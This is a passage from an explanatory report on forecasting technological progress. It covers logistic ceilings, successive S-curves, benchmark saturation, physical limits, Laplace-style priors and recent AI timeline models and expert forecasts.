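where D is the current level, K the ceiling and r the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − D/K), so at a tenth of its ceiling a technology still grows at 90% of its original rate.

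The same factor, 1 − D/K, explains why a logistic curve falls below its early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. The solution is D = K/(1 + Ce^(−rt)), which at first is practically equal to the exponential E = (K/C)e^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives

D/E = Ce^(−rt) / (1 + Ce^(−rt)) = 1 − D/K

The gap stays small until the midpoint is only a few doubling times away.

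| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left to the midpoint, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If measurements are typically off by 10%, the error hides the bend until the technology reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. A technology that doubles every two years would then reach half its ceiling about six years later.

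Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the forecaster knows the original exponential exactly. In practice, forecasters estimate r from the same data, and a slightly lower r hides most of the bend. Suppose the record runs from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and r is 10% a year. An exponential growing at 9.6% a year matches the logistic curve at both ends and never differs from it by more than 3%. If the exponential is matched to a longer record in the same way, the largest gap reaches 10% only when the record extends to about a quarter of the ceiling.

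More measurements help detect a ceiling if their errors are independent. They help less if shocks are permanent, because a few bad years in a row can then look like the start of a ceiling. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks to technology costs are permanent.

### Why fitted ceilings are unreliable

The logistic equation also assumes that the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers S-shaped curves in general, including one in which growth stays exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then slows. Two technologies with the same starting level and initial growth rate, but ceilings of 100 and 1,000, would then have identical records up to a level of 50, and even perfect data from that period could not tell them apart. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve would still get a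 definite ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula.

Early sales of a new product may contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it, because the first buyers may behave quite differently from the majority who come later. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated epidemics in a population with two groups that differed in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different sets of assumptions produced the same number of cases for 18 days, then the curves diverged sharply.

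Early estimates of the ceiling are poor even when the true curve is logistic. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that data from only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve are consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings. The estimate of the ceiling depends mostly on data from after the midpoint, since early data mostly provide information about the growth rate.

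Sandberg and colleagues also ran a test with a true ceiling of 1. They took five noisy measurements, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they gave the model the correct rate. These averages are less impressive than they look because the method assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so guessing the middle of that range without any data would have given the right answer.

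The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling drift toward twice the current level, which amounts to predicting that the curve is now at its midpoint. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound in most cases. Both works also describe a second remedy, which is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling.

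A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict, wrongly, that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. Sandberg and colleagues reported at least ten times as many by September 2021. The model could not account for the second and third waves. Forecasts of peak oil have a longer history of failure. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising.

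The same thing happened with AI in 2026. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the implied ceiling was about four hours. By early March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that ceiling, even at the lower end of METR's confidence interval.

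The logistic curve had fitted the earlier data well, and its mean squared error was about a twelfth of the error for METR's exponential. But that comparison used errors in the horizons themselves, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated it, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The preprint presented its curve as evidence that forecasts from these data are fragile, not as a firm prediction. It was right about the fragility, since two curves that fitted the same models gave completely different forecasts for the next month.

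### One S-curve after another

A technology can keep improving after every existing method has levelled off, provided that better methods replace them. Suppose a new method arrives every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. Each method follows its own S-curve, but the best performance available rises tenfold per decade. In general,

long-run growth rate = ln(ratio of successive ceilings) / years between new methods

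which in this example is (ln 10)/10, or 23% a year. The speed at which each method improves doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only how bumpy the overall curve is. If the interval between methods doubled to 20 years, long-run growth would halve. If no further method arrived, performance would level off at the last ceiling, and nothing in the earlier trend would have given warning of it.

Methods can also build on each other instead of competing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* treats a language model's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the product keeps rising after one part levels off, as long as the other is still improving. The preprint proves that a product of several evenly spaced logistic curves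 keeps rising substantially until the last curve has passed its midpoint. The product's growth slows each time a curve levels off, though, so a fixed set of methods can't sustain a constant growth rate.

Fitted to METR's data, this model put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The faster growth that METR reported in November 2026 shows no sign of the second slowdown. Either the fitted date was wrong or some further improvement was driving growth by then. The preprint's more general argument still holds. If progress comes from a series of such methods, anyone who extends METR's trend is predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

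Successive S-curves can explain almost any steady trend after the fact, so the idea needs testing on individual technologies. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected performance records for technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, displays and car batteries. They fitted several models to 25 of the technologies, leaving out the last five years of data, and then used the models to forecast those years. One of the models was their own "step and wait" model, in which performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again.

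| Model | Median error, using past performance only | Median error, using other data as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | n/a |
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.24 means a forecast was off by about 27%. The other data included the year a technology entered the market and the number of its competitors. Without these data, a forecast of no improvement for five years would have been more accurate than either smooth curve.

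That result counts less against S-curves than it seems to, because a technology near its ceiling would also stay flat. The stronger evidence against them is that flat periods often ended. Sood and colleagues estimate that optical storage went almost 11 years between improvements on average, and that a typical improvement multiplied its density by about 3.6. Someone who fitted an S-curve during one of those flat periods would have wrongly concluded that the technology had reached its ceiling.

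New technologies did not always overtake old ones permanently on the first attempt, either. Liquid crystal displays first surpassed cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but cathode ray tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. In the simple version of the theory, their resolution would already have been levelling off.

Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so some flat periods may reflect when companies chose to launch products rather than when engineers made advances. They also tested only one five-year period, ending in 2009, which is too short to compare long-run forecasts.

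### When the test runs out

Sometimes a curve flattens because the measure has a ceiling, even though the technology doesn't. For example, no model can score above 100% on a test.

METR's formula for success on a task shows how this happens. If tasks take people a time T and the model's time horizon is h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (T/h)^β). Suppose the horizon grows exponentially, so that h = h₀e^(gt). The score on a test made up of such tasks is then

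P(t) = 1 / (1 + (T/h₀)^β e^(−βgt))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and an early growth rate of βg. Exponential growth in one measure therefore produces an S-curve in the other.

With β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of seven minutes scores about 10% on one-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of nine hours scores 90%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rise from 10% to 90% takes just under two years. After that, models' scores hardly differ, because a tenfold increase in the horizon, from 99 hours to 990, raises the score only from 99% to 99.9%.

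ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Later models can't improve on the adapted-setup score, however capable they are. The March scores were equally uninformative, because models of very different ability can all score close to zero.

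METR designed time horizons partly to avoid this problem, since a horizon has no maximum. But a fixed set of tasks still limits what METR can measure in practice. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its horizon is longer than the longest of them, and METR has to estimate it by extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. The figures METR published in November come from new, harder tasks.

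### Limits from arithmetic and physics

Some ceilings can be calculated before progress reaches them, without relying on past trends. An electric motor that turns 90% of its energy into motion can become at most about 11% more efficient, however steadily motors have improved in the past.

The same arithmetic applies to parts of AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other improvements have no such obvious limit. By one measure cited there, the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

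Even if one part of a process can improve without limit, the other parts can limit how much the whole process improves. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing, reducing one step's computing to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Further gains have to come from the other step.

Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips' energy efficiency can rise about 200-fold with the current way of making them. Landauer's principle sets a more distant limit, a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, a joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule could power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations.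 Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement.

The first limit, a 200-fold improvement, is fewer than eight doublings away, and the second, a three-millionfold improvement, is between 21 and 22 away. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the first in about 15 years and the second in about 43. The trend itself would give little warning, because a logistic curve at one two-hundredth of its ceiling is only 0.5% below the exponential it first followed.

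Physical limits depend on assumptions about the method, too. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for calculations that erase information. Reversible computing would avoid erasing it, so it could in theory use less energy than that minimum.

Forethought estimates that AI software has room to improve training efficiency by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. It starts from the roughly 10²⁴ calculations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. It assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ calculations, each as useful as one in the brain, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. Better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

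Every step of this calculation is uncertain, including the starting point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic reports that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If those models are about as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, they are only two orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, and the total room for improvement shrinks to between six and 12 orders of magnitude.

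The date of the limit depends at least as much on the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold a year for everything together. For the largest models, the lowest estimate is 2.5-fold. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 30 years at 2.5-fold a year and 12 years at tenfold. A gain of nine orders of magnitude would take 23 years at the slower rate and nine at the faster. Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit, because returns to research may diminish. A forecaster who uses a physical limit as the K in a logistic curve will therefore probably predict too much progress.

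### Can the record show how much is left?

Ecologists face a similar problem and can use repeat sightings to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If nearly every animal in a new sample belongs to a known species, few common species are likely to be missing, but if many belong to new species, there are probably many more to find.

In the random-search model from the beginning of the report, if researchers have made N of M possible discoveries, a fraction N/M of new searches will turn up something already known. Dividing N by that fraction gives M, the ceiling. For example, if a field has 60 known discoveries and 30% of new searches repeat one of them, the total is about 200, so about 140 remain.

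Real species aren't all equally easy to find. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao therefore uses the rarest sightings. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the number still unseen is at least about

f₁² / (2f₂)

If 20 species are seen once and 10 are seen twice, at least about 20 more are missing from the sample. The formula gives a lower bound because some species may be so hard to find that they almost never appear in a sample.

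An estimate based on repeated finds covers only what current methods can reach, which is a serious problem for research. In the hypothetical mining region, prospectors who could search only the surface would keep finding the same 100 deposits and conclude that they had found everything, although another 900 lay underground. The estimate also assumes that the stock doesn't grow while people search it.

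Research records also rarely include repeated discoveries. Scientists have little reason to publish a result that turns out to be known, and they usually check the literature to avoid repeating one. One repeat that happened to become public was Kevin Barreto's solution to Erdős problem 333, which Erdős had already solved in print in 1977. Nobody can use such cases to estimate how many results remain to be found without knowing how many other repeats went unreported.

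A ceiling is easier to estimate for oil, because companies record how much they extract and geology limits how much there is. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the total amount of crude oil the United States has produced by conventional methods. The midpoint falls in June 1976, six years after the peak Hubbert had predicted for American production. The estimated ceiling has a margin of error of only 2.8%.

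But the data already cover 85% of that curve. Since only 15% of the oil remains, an error of 2.8% of the total is almost a fifth of what is left. The precision also depends on counting only conventional oil. Shale oil, which companies extract by a different method, began its own S-curve, so even an accurate estimate of the remaining conventional oil would have been a poor guide to total American production.

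## What do the models say about when a transformative technology arrives?

Even if a technology's ceiling is far away, a forecaster has to estimate when the technology will reach a particular level below it. That estimate depends on how far away the level is and how steadily the technology progresses toward it. Two models can give the same average wait but widely different chances of a very early or very late arrival.

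### One target, four models

Suppose a technology will transform society once it performs 1,000 times as well as it does today. If its performance doubles every year, that will take about ten years, because ten doublings multiply performance by 1,024.

Suppose instead that success depends on five discoveries, made one after another, and that discoveries arrive at random, one every two years on average. The average wait is again ten years. The wait for each discovery has a standard deviation of two years, and the variances of independent waits add, so the total wait has a standard deviation of 2√5, or about 4.5 years.

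The forecaster may also not know how many discoveries the technology requires. If the number is equally likely to be anything from one to nine, its average is still five. The randomness of the waits contributes a variance of 5 × 2², or 20, as before. The number of discoveries has a variance of 6.7, which adds 6.7 × 2², or about 27. The standard deviation is therefore about √47, or 6.8 years.

Finally, suppose the technology requires five discoveries, but there is a 10% chance that one of them is impossible. The average wait is then infinite, because in a tenth of cases the technology never arrives, but the median wait rises only from 9.3 years to 10.

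| Model | Average wait | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Five discoveries | 10 years | 4.9 years | 9.3 years | 16 years |
| One to nine discoveries | 10 years | 1.8 years | 9.1 years | 19 years |
| Five discoveries, one perhaps impossible | Infinite | 5.0 years | 10 years | Never |

The exponential forecast looks exact only because the example leaves out random shocks. If yearly shocks were as large as Farmer and Lafond's cost data suggest for a technology improving this fast, the arrival date would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 years.

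New evidence also affects the two forecasts differently. After four years of yearly doubling, the target is six years away. But after four years without any of the five discoveries, the expected wait is still ten years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The discovery models in this example assume a known rate. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), we have no past successes from which to estimate that rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

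Laplace's rule treats each day, or each year of research, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

After n failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail too is the chance of n + m failures divided by the chance of n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the share of successes among all trials if we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

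Tom Davidson applied the rule to AGI in a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The rule therefore gave a 20% chance (1 − 65/81) of success in the following 16 years, by 2036.

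Davidson did not trust this figure. The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to keep the structure of the rule but replace the initial 50% with a more reasonable number, called the first-trial probability. A second number, the virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

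1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 failures lower the estimate to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the last two changes implausibly small and implausibly large, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. With v equal to 1, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, and the chance of success in the next m trials is

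m/(N + n + m − 1)

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other goals. The most relevant were 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientific fields had aimed for and achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures this list leaves out, Davidson took 1/300 a year as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Davidson also derived a figure of about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures, and one below 1/130 from the rarity of past technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson considered all these arguments weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

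With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%. It was 8.9% at the top of the range of first-trial probabilities and 1.5% at the bottom. The 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not have been surprised by them.

The starting date can matter more. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age contained much less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 3%.

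### Three definitions of a trial

Counting years doesn't account for how much research is done in each one, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Every doubling of total effort then has the same unknown chance of success, as in the priors on difficulty discussed earlier.

To keep the definitions consistent, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year figures applied to a field whose effort grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, roughly 2.6 times as fast, so the 64 years since Dartmouth count as about 164 ordinary years and the 16 years to 2036 as about 41. The formula then gives a probability of 41/504, or 8%, twice the calendar-year result.

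The third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the most computing anyone had used to train an AI system. The price of computing had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. The largest training run so far, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. The chance of AGI was 7% if the largest run cost $100 million by 2036, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson raised the central estimate to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to the idea that serious attempts could begin only once computing on the scale of a human brain became affordable.

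Davidson then combined the three definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

### When success takes several achievements

Davidson also considered models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. This assumption makes early success much less likely, but it hardly changes the forecast for 2036.

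For example, a model with a single goal and a first-trial probability of 1/101 gives a 50% chance of success within 100 years. A model with three independent goals, each with a first-trial probability of 1/27, gives the same chance of achieving all three in that time. The chance of complete success in the first ten years is 9% with one goal and 2% with three. After 64 years without complete success, however, the chance of achieving it in the next 16 years is 9% with one goal and 11% with three.

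The forecasts become similar because the three-goal model doesn't specify how many goals researchers have already achieved, and by then they may well have achieved two. Learning that they had achieved two would raise the chance from 11% to 15%, while learning that they had achieved none would lower it to 0.3%. Davidson also found that in models where the achievements have to come in a fixed order, the chance of success per trial after a few decades was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

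### What has happened since

At the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance (10/379) of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2% in 2020, because six more years have passed without AGI and only ten remain. The calculation leaves out evidence of AI progress by design, even though AI systems went from writing short passages of text to solving famous open problems in mathematics in those six years. Davidson listed this omission among the framework's main weaknesses and noted that some people would consider such progress the most important evidence available.

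Davidson later built a model that did use such evidence, the Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how much computing AGI requires and how AI speeds up its own development. With Davidson's settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. But computing and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, describes its own newer model. With updated inputs, the Full Takeoff Model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

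The 8% estimate is therefore best read as a reasonable starting point for someone in 2020 who knew how much effort had gone into AI but nothing about its results, rather than as a current forecast.

### Counting insights

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that Davidson's framework would be of little use to a forecaster who knew what fraction of the work was already done. The Median Group, a research group, tried to base a forecast on that fraction. Its model treats AI progress as an accumulation of insights, advances in understanding that let AI do more without using more resources.

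According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the Median Group counted past discoveries that seemed at least as significant as LSTMs. It fitted a straight line to the count since 1945, then assumed a probability distribution for the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers had already found.

Suppose researchers have found F insights in T years, and these are a fraction φ of the total. Then F(1 − φ)/φ insights remain, and at F/T insights a year they will take

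T (1 − φ)/φ

years. F has cancelled out. A historian who counted 50 important insights and one who counted 500 would predict the same date, provided that both found a steady rate and assumed the same φ. The historical record can support the assumption of a steady rate, but it can't show what φ is, because a straight line looks the same whether it is near its end or near its beginning.

| Fraction of insights found | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the total grows by 5% a year |
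|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 80 | 14 |
| 20% | 320 | 32 |
| 5% | 1,520 | 60 |

The table takes T as 80 years. The last column shows that the assumption of a constant rate is also important, particularly when most of the insights remain. Epoch AI notes that the rate could fall because the easiest insights may be gone, or rise because research effort is growing.

Users can enter their own beliefs about φ or use a Pareto distribution. With the Pareto distribution, Epoch AI reports a median date after the year 3000. The distribution's exponent largely determines that date. Epoch AI's results correspond roughly to an exponent of 0.23, which gives an even chance that AGI requires more than 20 times as many insights as researchers have found so far.

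Epoch AI compared the insights model with Davidson's framework and with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI system.

| Model | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
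| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |

The three models give almost the same probability for 2030 but very different ones for 2050. The first two leave a large probability that AGI requires many unforeseen breakthroughs. The third assumes that AGI mainly requires computing power, which had been growing exponentially for decades. When Epoch AI's staff combined the five models in their review, they gave 3% of the weight to the insights model and 50% to biological anchors.

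### The threshold problem

Extrapolating an exponential trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level the technology has to reach. If the current level is A, the required level is A* and the growth rate is g, then

years left = ln(A*/A) / g

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the threshold, a large error in the threshold causes a much smaller error in the wait. In the example at the start of this section, raising the target from 1,000 times today's performance to a million times would double the wait from ten years to 20. But estimates of the threshold for AI can differ by much more than a factor of 1,000. Cotra's anchors ranged from 10²⁴ operations, based on the learning in one human lifetime, to about 10⁵², the high end of an estimate based on all of evolution. Even if the combined effect of more computing and better software grew 13-fold every year, covering those 28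 orders of magnitude would take 25 years.

Hans Moravec, an early forecaster who used the brain as a threshold, predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010. By 1999, he had moved the date to 2040.

The AI Futures Model sets its threshold by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think corresponds to this milestone. The model then simulates when AI will reach it, allowing for changes in computing and staff and help from AI itself.

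Nobody knows which horizon to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked in December 2025 whether one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote that horizons at 80% success were on course to reach about six hours by the end of 2026. The table shows how long a simple exponential would take to get from there to various thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

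| Horizon required | Years left, doubling every 3.6 months | Years left, doubling every 6.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| One working year | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Three working years | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 working years | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The faster rate is METR's estimate from November 2026, and the slower one is its original long-run trend. Raising the threshold from one month to 100 years, a factor of 1,200, adds about three years at the faster rate and six at the slower.

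The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. METR's series began with a model from 2019, so all but the last figure in the table fall within that limit.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rests on a judgement about what a horizon means in practice, which can't be derived from the trend.

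By August, the forecasters doubted that any finite horizon would be enough, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second has a clearer threshold. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the increase above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would correspond to the Automated Coder. The increase therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 21 months at that rate. A 32-fold threshold, the full model's median, would add less than four months.

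All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

### Does the assumed acceleration produce the early dates?

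Most versions of the AI Futures Model assume that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never becomes infinite, so the doubling time has to shrink at some point. But this argument doesn't show how soon it will shrink or by how much.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that the model relies far too heavily on this assumption. Changing the one parameter that controls it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It also argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter.

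The objection is right that the model is sensitive to the assumed acceleration, but removing the acceleration doesn't by itself make the dates distant. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a purely exponential trend moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When Kokotajlo also used the more recent doubling time of about four months, the prediction became 2030. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was shorter still.

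METR also built a simpler model, with eight parameters instead of 33, that doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that as computing and software improve, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along a logistic curve toward 100%. Its median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

This model also has a threshold problem. METR assumed that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would take between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. METR's starting assumptions imply that effective computing was growing about 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 37.5% automation at the start of 2026 to 99% would take three years at the low end of the range and more than eight at the high end.

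Thomas Kwa of METR believes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall. He uses "a wall" to mean roughly that growth in computing and staff slows around 2030, no new AI designs appear, and companies find nothing else worth scaling up. Forecasters who extend the trend assume that enough new ideas will arrive, which the discovery models leave open.

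### How far the forecasts have moved

Changes to a model can move its dates as much as new evidence does. An earlier model by the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, put the superhuman coder, a slightly more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 at its median settings. The December 2025 model put the same milestone in December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before that milestone, after the forecasters added diminishing returns to software research and corrected a programming mistake. Another year came from including the computing needed for experiments.

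The dates then moved earlier again. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. All the forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

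The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

The new dates don't depend on super-exponential growth in time horizons. Three simpler extrapolations that leave out further acceleration from automation put the replacement of human researchers between late 2027 and mid-2028. But two of them rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps, which may be too optimistic. METR's estimate is also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end of that range, there would have been little acceleration to explain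 with the AI Futures Model.

### What panels of experts expect

Other forecasts give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century, rather than later or never.

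The milestone is much broader than automated coding, which explains part of the gap. But it resembles the white-collar milestone that Lifland and colleagues say has up to a 65% chance of being reached before 2028, so there is also a real disagreement of about two decades.

Recent results count against the later dates. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI did so in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Among the groups Todd scored, it was mostly the leaders of AI companies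 who overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's clearest examples of underestimation come from mathematics, programming and revenue, but the panel's milestone also covers occupations in which good work is hard to define and check. Eighteen months of results are good evidence that the panels underestimated how fast AI would improve at measurable tasks, but much weaker evidence about when it will outperform professionals in all of those occupations.

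## What happens when AI does the research?

The idea production function takes research effort as given. For most of history, though, technology also affected how many people could have ideas. Better farming fed more people, who came up with more improvements, some of them in farming.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that the population grows until it has used up the extra food. The growth rate of the population P is then proportional to its size, so dP/dt = cP², where c is a constant, and

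P(t) = 1 / (c(T − t))

This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, T.

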